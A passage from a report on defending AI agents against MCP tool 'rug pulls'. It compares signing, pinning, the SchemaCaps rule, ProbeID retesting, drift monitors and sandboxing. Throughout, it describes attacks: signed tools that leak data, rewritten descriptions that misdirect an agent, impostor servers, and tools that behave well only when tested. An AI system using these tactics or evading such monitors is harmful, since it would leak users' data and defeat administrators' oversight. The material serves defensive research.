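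In Metere's largest test, a language model generated 14,378 forged documents and 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list, and the host refused them all. These totals are less informative than they look because the host accepts only exact names and valid signatures, and the model had no private key, so better guesses couldn't have helped. A smaller set of adversarial tests was more useful because it exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which didn't check whether a document belonged to the site serving it.

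### What people can use in 2026

Docker (2025), which makes software for packaging programs in isolated containers, signs the MCP servers it builds for its catalogue. Each catalogue entry records the exact revision of the source code, and users can check the signature and its record in a transparency log. Docker's gateway, a program between agents and servers, can also verify a server image's signature before using the image.

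Every night an automated job looks for newer source code and proposes updates. As of December 2025, two AI coding agents reviewed the proposed changes and people made the final decision, though Docker planned to eventually approve most updates automatically. The reviews had found logic errors with security implications but nothing malicious. The signature therefore covers Docker's build and review, so an administrator who relies on it is trusting Docker more than the original author. It doesn't cover the whole catalogue, because developers also contribute servers that they build and package themselves, outside Docker's control.

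NVIDIA signs the agent skills it publishes. According to its guide, *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature covers the whole skill folder, including scripts and reference files. Signing only SKILL.md would leave those files unprotected. NVIDIA scans each skill before publishing it and adds a card that lists the skill's owner, dependencies and known risks. Users check the signature with a separate program. The guide states, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

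Two details weaken the check. The guide has users download NVIDIA's root certificate from the same GitHub repository as the skills. An intruder who controlled the repository could replace both, and new users would see a valid signature, although the check would fail for anyone who had saved the old certificate. The guide also recommends strict checking, which fails if somebody has added unsigned files to the folder, but the example commands in NVIDIA's announcement turn it off, so a user who copied them wouldn't detect an added script.

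Windows comes closest to signing the tool definitions themselves. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced that servers in the Windows registry would need code signing and could not change their tool definitions while running. A public preview of the registry followed in November 2025. Under Microsoft's *Register an MCP server from an app with package identity*, the supplier lists the tools, with their descriptions and schemas, in a file inside the package. The list must match what the server returns when it runs, and production packages need a certificate from an authority in Microsoft's root programme. To reword a description, the supplier has to issue a new signed package. Microsoft still labels the feature pre-release.

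Other tools support signing but set weak requirements for it. NuGet's *Mcpb.Cli 0.3.5*, a program for packaging local MCP servers, can sign and verify packages, but it accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can create under any name. Stacklok packages servers in containers and signs them through Sigstore, but its check on the origin of the underlying package is informational and does not block packages of unknown origin.

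Bhardwaj lists Sigstore-style signing and a public log of new releases as future work for skill registries in general. The systems are at quite different stages.

| System | What carries the signature | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Docker catalogue | Containers of the servers that Docker builds | In use |
| NVIDIA skills | Whole skill folders | In use; NVIDIA calls the signing an experiment |
| Microsoft registry for Windows | Packages that include tool definitions | Pre-release |
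| Metere's admission check | A server's identity and clearance level | In Enclawed's software only |
| ETDI, from Bhatt and colleagues | Tool definitions | Prototype |
| Sharif's draft | Tool definitions and messages | Proposal |
| Bhardwaj's registry protocol | Skills | Future work |

Enclawed's admission check depends on a signed document that public servers don't yet publish, so for Gmail the host relies on a signed file that Enclawed supplies with its own software. When the check fails, the open edition of that software reports a warning and lets the host go ahead, while the stricter edition refuses the connection.

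MCP requires none of these signatures. Its Security Interest Group, a forum that sorts security proposals for the protocol, is gathering requirements for signed assertions and trusted keys, among other subjects. According to its charter, the group is also considering whether a change after approval should be treated as a versioning matter, a reason to ask for approval again or a security event. Until the project settles on a format, a supplier who signs tool definitions can't expect most clients to check the signatures.

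### Harmful releases with valid signatures

Aun and colleagues built a validly signed tool that leaked confidential data while doing its advertised job. They cite a real-world precedent in XZ, a widely used compression program in which hidden malicious code was discovered in 2024. A maintainer had signed the affected releases, so their signatures would have passed verification.

The same case shows how a trusted publisher can turn hostile. The person behind the XZ backdoor spent about two years earning the project's trust before adding it. A tool's owner might also sell it to someone less scrupulous and hand over the signing key. An administrator who approves a publisher is predicting that its future releases will be acceptable, and the signature on a later release can't show whether that prediction still holds. Even a reputable supplier might add and sign a feature that emails invoices to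 customers, without suspecting that this administrator would have refused it.

A thief with the publisher's key can sign anything, and clients will treat the result as genuine until someone notices and revokes the key. This could do more damage than a single altered tool, because every client that accepts the publisher's updates automatically would accept the false one. Pinning works better here because the thief's new text wouldn't match the stored hash. ETDI would also pause and prompt the user for approval under its rules for new versions and changed content, but the request would appear to come from a trusted publisher.

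Defenders of signing reply that it makes changes attributable and revocable, the purposes Microsoft gives for its own requirement. Attribution is very useful when the signer is a company with contracts and a reputation. If Friday's description is harmful, the supplier can't easily deny that its key signed it, and investigators can look for every other release signed with that key. Attribution deters much less when anyone can publish under a new name. The people who published malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace could have signed each one with a new key and then abandoned the key.

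Revocation lets one decision stop a publisher's harmful tools on every client that checks for it, so users don't each have to discover a bad release alone. It can't recall an email that the agent has already sent. Many agent systems don't yet fully support revocation. Metere's host honours an expiry date on a signer's key but leaves online revocation of stolen keys to future work, and the verification steps in the NVIDIA guide don't include checking whether a certificate is still valid.

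## Asking again only when a tool gains new powers

Pinning delays an agent over a one-word edit, while a client that trusts signatures accepts anything a known supplier adds. Supporters of the third view, which falls between these two, argue that most changes to a tool are harmless and that asking about every one teaches people to click yes. They want the client to ask again only if a change increases the tool's authority, meaning what an agent can do by calling it. The agent keeps working if the supplier rewords the invoice tool's description, but the client asks if the supplier adds an option to send invoices to an outside address.

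### How people answer repeated questions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for a long time asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. People can stop paying close attention to such requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans.

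A controlled test gives better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, since most commands are safe. A research vendor paid 1,053 people to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. The 17% matters just as much, because even people who had answered few questions approved about five in six dangerous commands. Asking less often might prevent the decline but wouldn't raise the initial 17%.

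Salerno, Gao and colleagues found similar habits among programmers when they surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default, while 47.7% believed they read requests carefully. The strongest support for the third view comes from the 76.6% who said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If people save their attention for requests that look risky, a client should avoid asking them to review rewordings.

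Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and links 80 of them to automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. Wang, Li and Tian reviewed 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) and warn that "always allow" silently widens what the user trusts.

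Evidence from code review supports the same conclusion. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions and found that approval of code written by AI agents rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Reviewers also wrote less in their comments. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload fits this pattern better than justified trust, though the reviewers may have had good reasons to trust the agents more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models attention as a limited supply that too many questions use up. Its fatigue curve comes from a simulation, so it illustrates the argument without adding evidence for it.

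### The precedent of browser extensions

Chrome has long used a rule like this for extensions, small programs that people add to a browser. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* explains that an extension declares the permissions it needs, such as access to the user's history or to certain websites. When an update arrives, the browser compares the new list with every permission the user has ever granted and not revoked. If the update would increase the extension's privileges, Chrome disables the extension and notifies the user, who can accept the new permissions and turn it back on.

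When an extension updates, Chrome doesn't ask the user about new permissions that it treats as harmless or that an earlier grant already implies. For example, an extension with access to every google.com site can add maps.google.com without a new prompt. Someone who installed version 1 with a permission isn't asked again if version 2 drops it and version 3 restores it. New code doesn't trigger a prompt either, as long as the extension's permissions stay within those already granted.

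Publishers can lose many users under this rule. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock, an extension developer, describes losing that many within a few days of an update that required one more permission, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an average day. Some of the 50,000 presumably made a sensible choice, since the new permission let the extension change websites' access to the camera and microphone. But the risk of such losses also gives publishers a reason to request broad permissions in the first version, when they have no users to lose.

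Researchers have applied the same principle to agents. *Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. The system automatically applies policy updates that only remove permissions, but needs approval for updates that add any. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, only 6% of updates needed approval. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents Conleash, which lets a user approve a boundary, such as searches within one project folder, and asks again only when a call would cross it. In a replay of 984 recorded traces, Conleash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that went too far. Fifteen of the 16 people who tried it preferred it to ordinary prompts. However, Li and colleagues exclude malicious servers, which are the source of rug pulls.

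Chrome's rule works because the browser enforces a fixed list of permissions that extensions can request. MCP tools have no such list. Their closest equivalent is the input schema, so Ameur and colleagues propose a rule, SchemaCaps, that checks the schema for new powers.

### An update that breaks nothing

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its tool for running commands accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added an optional `shell` argument, which could be any string and let the agent choose the interpreter, the program that reads and runs the command.

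The update gave the agent a choice of interpreter that nobody had approved. If the user had allowed only certain commands, they would have written that restriction with one interpreter in mind, and another might do something different with the same text. A programmer would still call the change safe, because every call that worked before the update still worked afterwards.

Ameur and colleagues separate two properties that are easy to confuse. A change is backward compatible if the new schema accepts every call that the old one accepted. It is non-amplifying if the arguments that carry authority can take no combination of values that they couldn't take before. With ⊆ meaning "is contained in", the definitions are:

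```
Backward compatible:   calls(old)  ⊆ calls(new)
Non-amplifying:        powers(new) ⊆ powers(old)
```

Here `calls` is the set of calls that a schema accepts, and `powers` is the set of value combinations that the authority-bearing arguments can take across those calls. The two inclusions run in opposite directions, so a change can easily satisfy one and fail the other.

An argument carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, on whose behalf the tool acts or how it runs something. An argument that specifies which project to modify or where to send results carries authority, but one that limits the number of search results does not. By default, SchemaCaps treats every argument as carrying authority. The client's owner can label some as harmless, but the server can't, so a supplier gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument a harmless-sounding name.

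The comparison uses each argument's effective value, which is the value in the call or, if the call omits the argument, the schema's default. If there is neither, the effective value is "the server decides". Before the Desktop Commander update, this was the only possible value for `shell`. Afterwards it could also be any string, so the change was backward compatible but amplifying.

Suppose the invoice tool's schema accepts an invoice number and rejects every other field. Four possible updates show how the properties combine.

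| Change to the invoice tool | Do all old calls still work? | Does the agent gain a power? | Does SchemaCaps ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier rewords the description | Yes | No | No |
| The tool accepts an optional address for sending results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The invoice number must now have exactly six digits | No | No | No |
| The tool requires an address for sending results | No | Yes | Yes |

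The third change could stop the agent from finding older invoices. SchemaCaps still accepts it because its purpose is to limit authority, not to keep the tool working.

### The SchemaCaps rule, step by step

When a server publishes a new definition for an approved tool, the client goes through these checks in order.

1. If the server's identity has changed, suspend the tool and ask.
2. If somebody has relabelled one of the tool's arguments as harmless since the approval, suspend the tool and ask.
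3. If the server has dropped the hint that the tool only reads data, or now marks it as destructive or as reaching outside systems, suspend it and ask.
4. If the input schema is the same, keep the approval. The client ignores a new description or title.
5. If the old schema contains rules that link one argument to another, or a reference that the client can't resolve, suspend the tool and ask.
6. Examine every argument not labelled harmless. Ask if an argument is new and the old schema rejected undeclared fields, if the schema has started to accept such fields, if an argument has become optional or can now be empty (`null`), or if its default has changed. Also ask if an argument that was required or had a default has disappeared.
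7. For each remaining argument, check whether the old schema allowed every value that the new one allows. Ask unless the answer is a clear yes.
8. If every check passes, transfer the approval to the new schema and add a signed entry to a log.

When the client suspends a tool, the user can approve the new version, approve it with a tighter policy on the arguments, or refuse. If the supplier later publishes a version that adds nothing to what the user approved, the client lifts the suspension without asking the user.

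Step 5 is necessary because checking arguments one at a time can miss a new combination. Suppose a tool requires either a file's ID or its full path, and an update drops that requirement. A call could already leave out either one, so checking each argument separately finds nothing new. But a call can now leave out both, and the server then picks the file. The client asks the user instead of trying to work out such cases. It may have to ask more often because, as the Agentic AI Foundation notes, the July 2026 release of MCP allows more elaborate input schemas.

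### What the proof and the benchmark establish

A supplier might try to gain a power through several small, harmless-looking updates. Ameur and colleagues prove that this can't work if each update made without asking the user again actually adds no powers, because the tool then never gets a power beyond those the user approved. They checked the proof in Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

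The proof assumes that the client compares schemas correctly, which is the harder part in practice. No program can decide for every pair of JSON schemas whether one accepts only what the other does. The prototype compares schemas with an existing library, which wrongly returned yes in 4 of 17 test cases. Ameur and colleagues corrected that error and added a random search for counterexamples, which makes a wrong yes less likely but can't rule one out.

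They then generated 600 schema changes small enough for a computer to list every possible value, so they knew the right answer for each. Of these, 330 were amplifying. The rule as first submitted for publication silently accepted 27 of them, mostly because it didn't account for the effect of removing a required argument. The corrected rule silently accepted none of the 330, nor any of the 333 amplifying changes in a second set. But it asked unnecessarily about 123 of the 270 changes in the first set that added no power (46%). The schemas were small and artificial, and real ones may contain cases that the generator never produced.

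In the staged attacks, which used a script in place of the model, SchemaCaps blocked every changed schema, as pinning had. A rule based on backward compatibility let them all through. Ameur and colleagues also replayed six real changes, including the one to Desktop Commander. SchemaCaps blocked all six, while the compatibility rule again accepted them all. The replay only compared recorded tool lists and did not run the servers.

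### How many questions each rule would have asked

To find out how often real tools gain powers, Ameur and colleagues collected the official MCP reference servers and 15 of the most downloaded servers from other publishers. They installed releases from January 2025 to September 2026 and queried each for its list of tools. They obtained lists from 604 releases of 39 packages and compared each release with the next.

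The input schemas of existing tools changed 1,197 times, and 580 of those changes were backward compatible. Among the backward-compatible changes, 412 widened at least one argument or let the tool accept fields it had previously rejected. Most of the 412 widened nothing that clearly carried authority, but at least 76 did. For instance, the web-scraping service Firecrawl gained an argument for a web address, and a tool for the code-hosting service GitLab gained one for a target project. Two of the paper's authors labelled the arguments separately and a third settled their disagreements, so the count of 76 depends on the judgement of people who had designed the rule.

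The changes were also concentrated in a few servers. A simple labeller that relies on argument names flagged 84 compatible changes. The authors confirmed 66 of these and added 10 that the labeller had missed. All 84 came from six servers, none of them official, and two packages accounted for 62. One of those two, a server for automating mobile phones, added two file-path arguments to 37 tools. The sample wasn't random and left out servers that people access over the web, so it shows that such changes happen in popular software but not how common they are overall.

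The table gives the number of times each rule would have asked for approval again for a tool that already existed.

| Rule | Requests | What it accepts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | Nothing |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | New descriptions and titles |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | New descriptions and titles, and schema changes that it judges to add no power |
| Ask unless old calls still work | 617 | New descriptions and titles, and all 580 compatible changes, including the 412 that widened something |

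SchemaCaps stopped all 412 widenings and asked only 28 more questions than the compatibility rule, so there is little reason to use the compatibility rule here. SchemaCaps asked 68% fewer questions than pinning whole definitions did. An even simpler rule, which asks unless the new schema accepts only calls that the old one accepted, asked 693 questions. It let through, without asking, 22 changes that SchemaCaps asked about, 7 of which SchemaCaps classified as amplifying.

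Users would notice a smaller reduction than 68%, since every rule also requires approval for entirely new tools. Including the 907 new tools in the sample, pinning whole definitions would lead to 2,911 approval requests and SchemaCaps to 1,552, a reduction of 47%.

### The price of ignoring descriptions

Pinning whole definitions led to 1,359 more questions than SchemaCaps did, and 807 of them concerned changes to a description or title alone. More than half of SchemaCaps' saving therefore comes from ignoring text that the model reads as instructions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that rewritten descriptions and added tools were the main kinds of change in MCP packages on npm, so a client that ignores descriptions misses a large share of the changes suppliers make.

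The most serious objection to SchemaCaps is that it lets through changes to a tool's description. If the invoice tool's supplier adds a sentence about private files to the description and leaves the schema alone, SchemaCaps passes the new description straight to the agent, whereas pinning would stop it for review. The tool has gained no power, but its description can still misdirect the agent's use of another tool, as happened in Invariant Labs' email experiment. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't address instructions hidden in descriptions. SchemaCaps is a good test of whether a tool's interface has widened, but it isn't a defence against rug pulls on its own.

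SchemaCaps also misses reworded descriptions, which can be a sign that the tool's behaviour has changed. If the behaviour changes but no part of the definition does, neither SchemaCaps nor pinning detects it.

Loosely written schemas leave another gap. A JSON schema accepts undeclared fields unless it forbids them, and the invoice tool's schema, as printed earlier, does not forbid them. It therefore already accepts an undeclared field for an outside address, with any value. If the supplier later declares that field as an optional argument, the change satisfies the definition of non-amplification, and SchemaCaps has no reason to ask for approval again. But the change can affect the agent's behavior considerably, because the model gets its list of arguments from the schema and was unlikely to supply an address before the schema listed one.

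### Whether fewer questions get better answers

Supporters of the third view assume that people will consider each question more carefully if the client asks fewer. An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and then answered only the questions those rules left open.

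The standing rules reduced the average number of questions from 18.0 to 10.9. They also made protection worse, as the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 were approved by a person and 15 ran automatically. When prompted about an unrequested action, people with standing rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that answered every question.

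Yan's experiment can't explain the difference. People who had already set rules may have felt protected and relaxed. The day was also short, so the group that answered everything had little time to tire, and nobody's real money or data was at stake. SchemaCaps differs too, because it selects questions by what has changed in a tool, whereas most of Yan's participants chose "ask" for nearly everything. Still, the result shows that asking fewer questions doesn't guarantee better answers.

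The information in an approval prompt seems to matter at least as much as when the prompt appears. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. That fell to 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact arguments, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. Organising the same facts around the consequence of approving lowered the rate to 24.2%, though with 20 people in each group this last drop could be chance. Better prompts took longer to read, about 33 seconds against 16, and people also rejected slightly more legitimate requests.

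A client that uses SchemaCaps can identify which argument caused the suspension, so it could show the administrator a message saying that the invoice tool can now send results to an outside address. That would be more useful than two long schemas side by side. It would also fit the advice in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) that developers should add friction at well-chosen moments so that people stop and think. Nobody has yet tested whether such messages help administrators make better decisions about changed tools.

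The evidence on fatigue also comes from people approving actions, which happens far more often than a tool changes. Anthropic writes of dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Across the pilot's 39 packages and 21 months, pinning whole definitions would have produced an average of two to three questions per package each month, and SchemaCaps fewer than one. These averages are somewhat low because Ameur and colleagues sampled at most 20 releases of each package. Changes also came in bursts, and in one case 37 tools changed together. Even so, a person with a handful of servers could probably keep up with either rule if tool changes were all they had to review. But someone who has already approved 50 commands that day may approve a changed tool out of habit.

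The difference between the rules matters much more for an organisation that runs hundreds of servers. Ameur and colleagues concede that even their 645 questions could lead people to approve without reading. They didn't measure how many of those questions a user would find unnecessary, and they leave a study with real users to future work.

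## Testing and confining what tools do at runtime

Pinning, signatures and SchemaCaps all check something the supplier wrote. Supporters of the fourth view think these checks protect the wrong thing, because harm comes from what a tool does, which can change while its definition stays the same.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formal argument. Its example is an email skill whose code sends whatever text the model gives it, and whose written instructions tell the model how to compose that text. A safe version uses a fixed template, while a harmful one includes confidential data. Both have the same code and interface, so a reviewer who examined only those would reach the same verdict on both. The paper proves that if a review can't tell a safe version from a leaking one, a sound approval rule has to keep checking both while they run.

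The proof doesn't apply when a reviewer can tell them apart, which a careful reader of the instructions might well do here. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the user's request and on the web pages and files in its prompt, and no reviewer can try every combination. Just before a tool call, the host has access to the exact arguments and the request, and can still stop the call.

Some researchers therefore retest a tool after approval and compare its behaviour with what it did before. Others limit what the tool can reach, so that a change in behaviour does less damage.

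### ProbeID: repeating the tests from the day of approval

Software testers have long sent the same inputs to two versions of a program and looked for differences. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to MCP tools.

1. When the administrator approves a tool, ProbeID generates test inputs from its input schema, such as the smallest and largest permitted values, or calls that leave out an optional argument. It sends them to the tool and stores the responses.
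2. It puts each response in a standard form. It drops fields that change on every call, such as timestamps and request numbers, and sorts the rest.
3. Before the agent relies on the tool again, ProbeID secretly draws a random sample of the stored inputs and sends them once more.
4. It scores each new response from 0 (the same as the stored one) to 1 (entirely different). The average score is the tool's distance from its approved behaviour.
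5. If several tools claim to be the approved one, ProbeID picks the one with the smallest distance. It refuses to choose if even that distance is too large, or if the runner-up is almost as close. If there is only one tool, it accepts the tool unless the distance is too large.

The sample has to be secret because a dishonest supplier who knew the tests could answer them correctly and cheat on everything else. After a refusal, the client can ask the administrator what to do.

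Chen and colleagues designed ProbeID mainly to catch impostors that copy a trusted tool's description. In a test with eight impostors for each genuine tool, ProbeID picked the genuine one 95.6% of the time. The better of two methods that chose by description did so about 11% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing among nine tools.

### How many tests are enough

Chen and colleagues prove that picking the closest tool gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of tests satisfies:

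```
m > (2/γ²) · ln(2(n + k)/δ)
```

Here `m` is the number of test inputs sent to each candidate, and `ln` is the natural logarithm. The `n + k` candidates are the `n` tools already in the registry and up to `k` impostors. `δ` (delta) is the highest chance of a wrong choice that the client will tolerate. `γ` (gamma), called the margin, is the smallest amount by which a wrong tool's expected distance exceeds the right tool's. The larger it is, the easier the wrong tools are to recognise.

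Suppose there are ten candidates, the margin is 0.5 and the client accepts a 5% chance of error:

```
2/γ²         = 2/0.25      = 8
2(n + k)/δ   = 20/0.05     = 400
ln(400)                    ≈ 5.99
m            > 8 · 5.99    ≈ 47.9
```

So 48 tests per candidate are enough, or 480 calls in all.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that one candidate's average over `m` random tests is off by `γ/2` or more to `2·exp(−mγ²/2)`. The chance that any candidate's average is that far off is at most `n + k` times this limit. If no average is that far off, the right tool has the smallest distance. Requiring the combined limit to stay below `δ` and solving for `m` gives the bound.

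The margin matters far more than the number of impostors, as the formula shows for a 5% chance of error.

| Candidates | Margin | Tests per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 48 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 54 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 192 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,199 |

Doubling the number of candidates adds six tests, while halving the margin quadruples the number of tests. A supplier who alters only a few responses is therefore much harder to catch than one who adds many copies to a registry.

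An administrator checking whether an approved tool has changed usually has only one candidate to test, the server now answering under the approved name. The same formula applies with one candidate, so 30 tests would be enough to refuse a changed tool with 95% probability at a margin of 0.5.

The guarantee for several candidates also assumes that the right tool is among them, that the tests are a random sample, and that one test doesn't affect the next. A tool that remembers earlier calls breaks the last assumption. In one experiment, a counter that added to its total on every call didn't match its stored record, and ProbeID refused it every time until each round of tests started with a fresh copy.

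When ProbeID is allowed to refuse tools, 48 tests still keep the chance of accepting a wrong tool below 5%, but it may also refuse the right one. In the ten-candidate example, it would need 192 tests to have at least a 95% chance of accepting the right tool.

### What happened when an agent used it

To test whether this helps in practice, Chen and colleagues gave an agent 16 tasks involving four servers for work such as unit conversion and medical calculations. They replaced each server with one that had the same name and definitions but returned some wrong values. They identified the wrong values by repeating the agent's calls on the original servers.

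Without ProbeID, 93 of the 1,476 checkable calls returned wrong values, and 15 of the 16 tasks received at least one wrong value. When ProbeID ran its full set of up to 512 tests on each tool, wrong values fell to 20 of 1,159 calls and affected 9 of the 16 tasks. ProbeID refused another 102 calls. It refused no calls when the servers were genuine. Two repeats of the experiment gave the same numbers of affected tasks.

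The benchmark counted every task as a success in every condition, including the ones where the agent had worked with wrong numbers. A company that judged its tools by whether the work got done wouldn't have noticed the replacement.

All the remaining wrong values came from two tools. One did calculations on stored tables of numbers, but the tests referred to tables that nobody had created, so the genuine server and its replacement both correctly answered that no such table existed. The other was a batch converter for which ProbeID could generate only seven different tests, none of which reached the altered conversions. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the wrong values from either tool.

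Each check took about 500 test calls, which can take minutes on a slow remote tool. A simpler comparison, which checks only whether two responses are identical, did about as well. With 32 tests per tool, it left 8 tasks affected and made 8,412 test calls, compared with 126,428 for the full version. That was a single run, and Chen and colleagues chose its settings after seeing earlier results. The simpler comparison also works poorly for tools whose answers naturally vary from call to call.

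### What repeated tests can't detect

ProbeID can't detect a change that affects only inputs it doesn't test, as the two surviving tools showed. It can also miss rare changes. In a further study, Chen and colleagues altered the responses to one input in twenty. The altered version passed for 14 of 22 local tools, even when ProbeID used every stored test, because the difference was too small to cross the threshold. After seeing those results, they added a sharper threshold, which caught such changes whenever the stored tests included an affected input.

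A more serious gap is that ProbeID can't detect side effects that leave a tool's responses unchanged. For example, the invoice tool could return the right amount and also send a copy of the invoice to a stranger. This kind of testing therefore protects the accuracy of the data an agent receives but does very little against leaks, the kind of attack Invariant Labs demonstrated.

The stored responses may also be wrong. If the tool was already returning wrong amounts when the administrator approved it, ProbeID will accept the tool only if it keeps returning them. Pinning has the same weakness when the first copy is harmful.

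Testing a tool also means running it, so Chen and colleagues confined their tests to calls that only read data or ran in a disposable environment. Otherwise, testing an email tool could mean sending 48 emails. A supplier who could recognise the tests, or had seen enough of them, could make the tool behave well whenever it was tested.

### Eleven weeks of real tools

To test how stable real tools are, Chen and colleagues recorded responses from 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers, fixed the version of each server, and sent the same inputs again eleven times over eleven weeks. Responses from seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although every recorded version number stayed the same.

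Three of the seven tools belonged to a weather server, and their responses changed with the weather. One recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. The distance between its responses and the original ones rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 after 55 days, while two other tools on the same server didn't change. The other three worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation because a dependency wasn't pinned. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of these cases. They excluded three further tools whose apparent changes came from the test equipment.

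Comparing behaviour is difficult for any tool that, like the weather server, reports on the world, because its answers should change when the world does. An invoice that was unpaid on Monday may be paid by Friday. An administrator would have to choose test records that don't change, such as an invoice from a closed year.

Chen and colleagues also applied the cruder comparison to the final round of responses, with up to 32 tests per tool. It refused 4 of the 59 tools, one of them because of a fault in the test equipment. The other three were among the seven tools that had changed. Of the four changed tools it accepted, three had only one recorded test each, which is too few to refuse any tool under the rule's threshold, and the fourth varied too much to begin with.

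ProbeID can also refuse a tool after an honest improvement. If the supplier fixes an error in how the invoice tool adds tax, the new responses won't match the stored ones, and the administrator has to approve the fix and record new responses. The one-word edit to the description would pass because ProbeID checks for changes in behaviour rather than text.

### Learning what is normal from ordinary use

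Other systems make test calls and also monitor the agent's real calls. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. Before the agent uses a server, MCPShield makes mock calls and has a language model judge whether the results fit the tool's description. During each call, it restricts the server to permitted files and network addresses and logs what the server does. Once it has logged a baseline of early calls, it compares recent calls with that baseline at regular intervals to detect drift. A language model scores the difference, and MCPShield rejects the server if the score is too high.

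Zhou and colleagues tested six models against 16 patterns of rug pull. The agents stopped none of them without MCPShield and between 78.5% and 97.5% with it, depending on the model. The drift check contributed only 1.4 to 26.7 percentage points. For five of the six models, the restrictions during calls stopped the most attacks, which supports confinement.

MCPShield also wrongly rejected harmless servers, at average rates from 2.4% to 29.4% depending on the model. DeepSeek V3.2 stopped the most rug pulls (97.5%) but rejected 18.8% of the harmless servers, while Gemini 3 Flash stopped 95.5% and rejected 3.2%. The method suits servers that run on the user's own machine, because the client can't log what a remote server does to files.

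Attacks are harder to detect when a monitor has access only to a server's responses. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes one such monitor, SHIELD, which treats a server's early responses as normal and flags later departures, such as missing fields or unusually large numbers. In tests on servers that turned harmful partway through a session, SHIELD reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 69.5% to 42.7%, with false alarms on 7.7% of harmless calls.

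SHIELD did poorly when the wrong answer looked ordinary. When a server returned real data about the wrong company or place, the attack succeeded 90.6% of the time without SHIELD and 74.0% with it. ProbeID should do better on such cases if one of its tests covers the change, because it already has the correct answer to each test question.

### Limiting what a tool can reach

Confinement can limit the harm a tool does even if nobody notices that the tool has changed. The simpler kind restricts which files and network addresses a server can use. MCP servers often run with broad privileges on the user's machine, and *AgentBound* (2025) proposes that each server declare the access it needs in a policy, much as phone apps do. A separate program then blocks everything else. The Daily Wallpaper tool described earlier, which began to search the user's documents weeks after approval, could not have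 opened them if its policy had allowed access only to the internet and the desktop picture.

The operating system enforces the rule, so it holds regardless of the tool's definition or the text that reaches the model. But someone still has to check that the declared access is reasonable, because a supplier who expects to want more access later can request it at the start, as extension developers can with Chrome.

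Limiting which files and addresses a tool can reach also leaves gaps. The signed tool that Aun and colleagues built leaked confidential data despite existing defences, including MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source program from Meta that restricts what MCP servers can reach. They propose stricter confinement that controls the data a tool holds each time it runs.

### Germline execution, step by step

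Aun and colleagues call their method germline execution. The name comes from biology, where changes the body acquires during life don't pass into the cells that produce the next generation. Similarly, no information the tool acquires during one run passes into the process that later runs start from.

The organisation first labels its data and decides which labels each destination may receive. Suppose a company uses a tool to process an invoice, labelled "finance", together with a payslip, labelled "HR". The agent may access both, but the tool uses an outside service to read scanned documents, and the company has cleared that service for finance data only.

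1. When the company installs the tool, the host checks its signature and starts it in a clean process, the germline. This process loads the tool's code but never receives any of the company's data.
2. For each call, the host looks at the labels and at the destinations the tool has declared, without reading the documents themselves. It groups the destinations by what they may see. Here the outside service forms one group and the agent another.
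3. The host makes a disposable copy of the clean process for each group. The copy for the outside service receives the invoice and only the name of the payslip. The copy for the agent receives both documents.
4. The copies run one after another, starting with the one that holds the least. They have no network connection of their own and must pass every request to a trusted program called the broker. The broker sends a request to the outside service only if it comes from that service's own copy.
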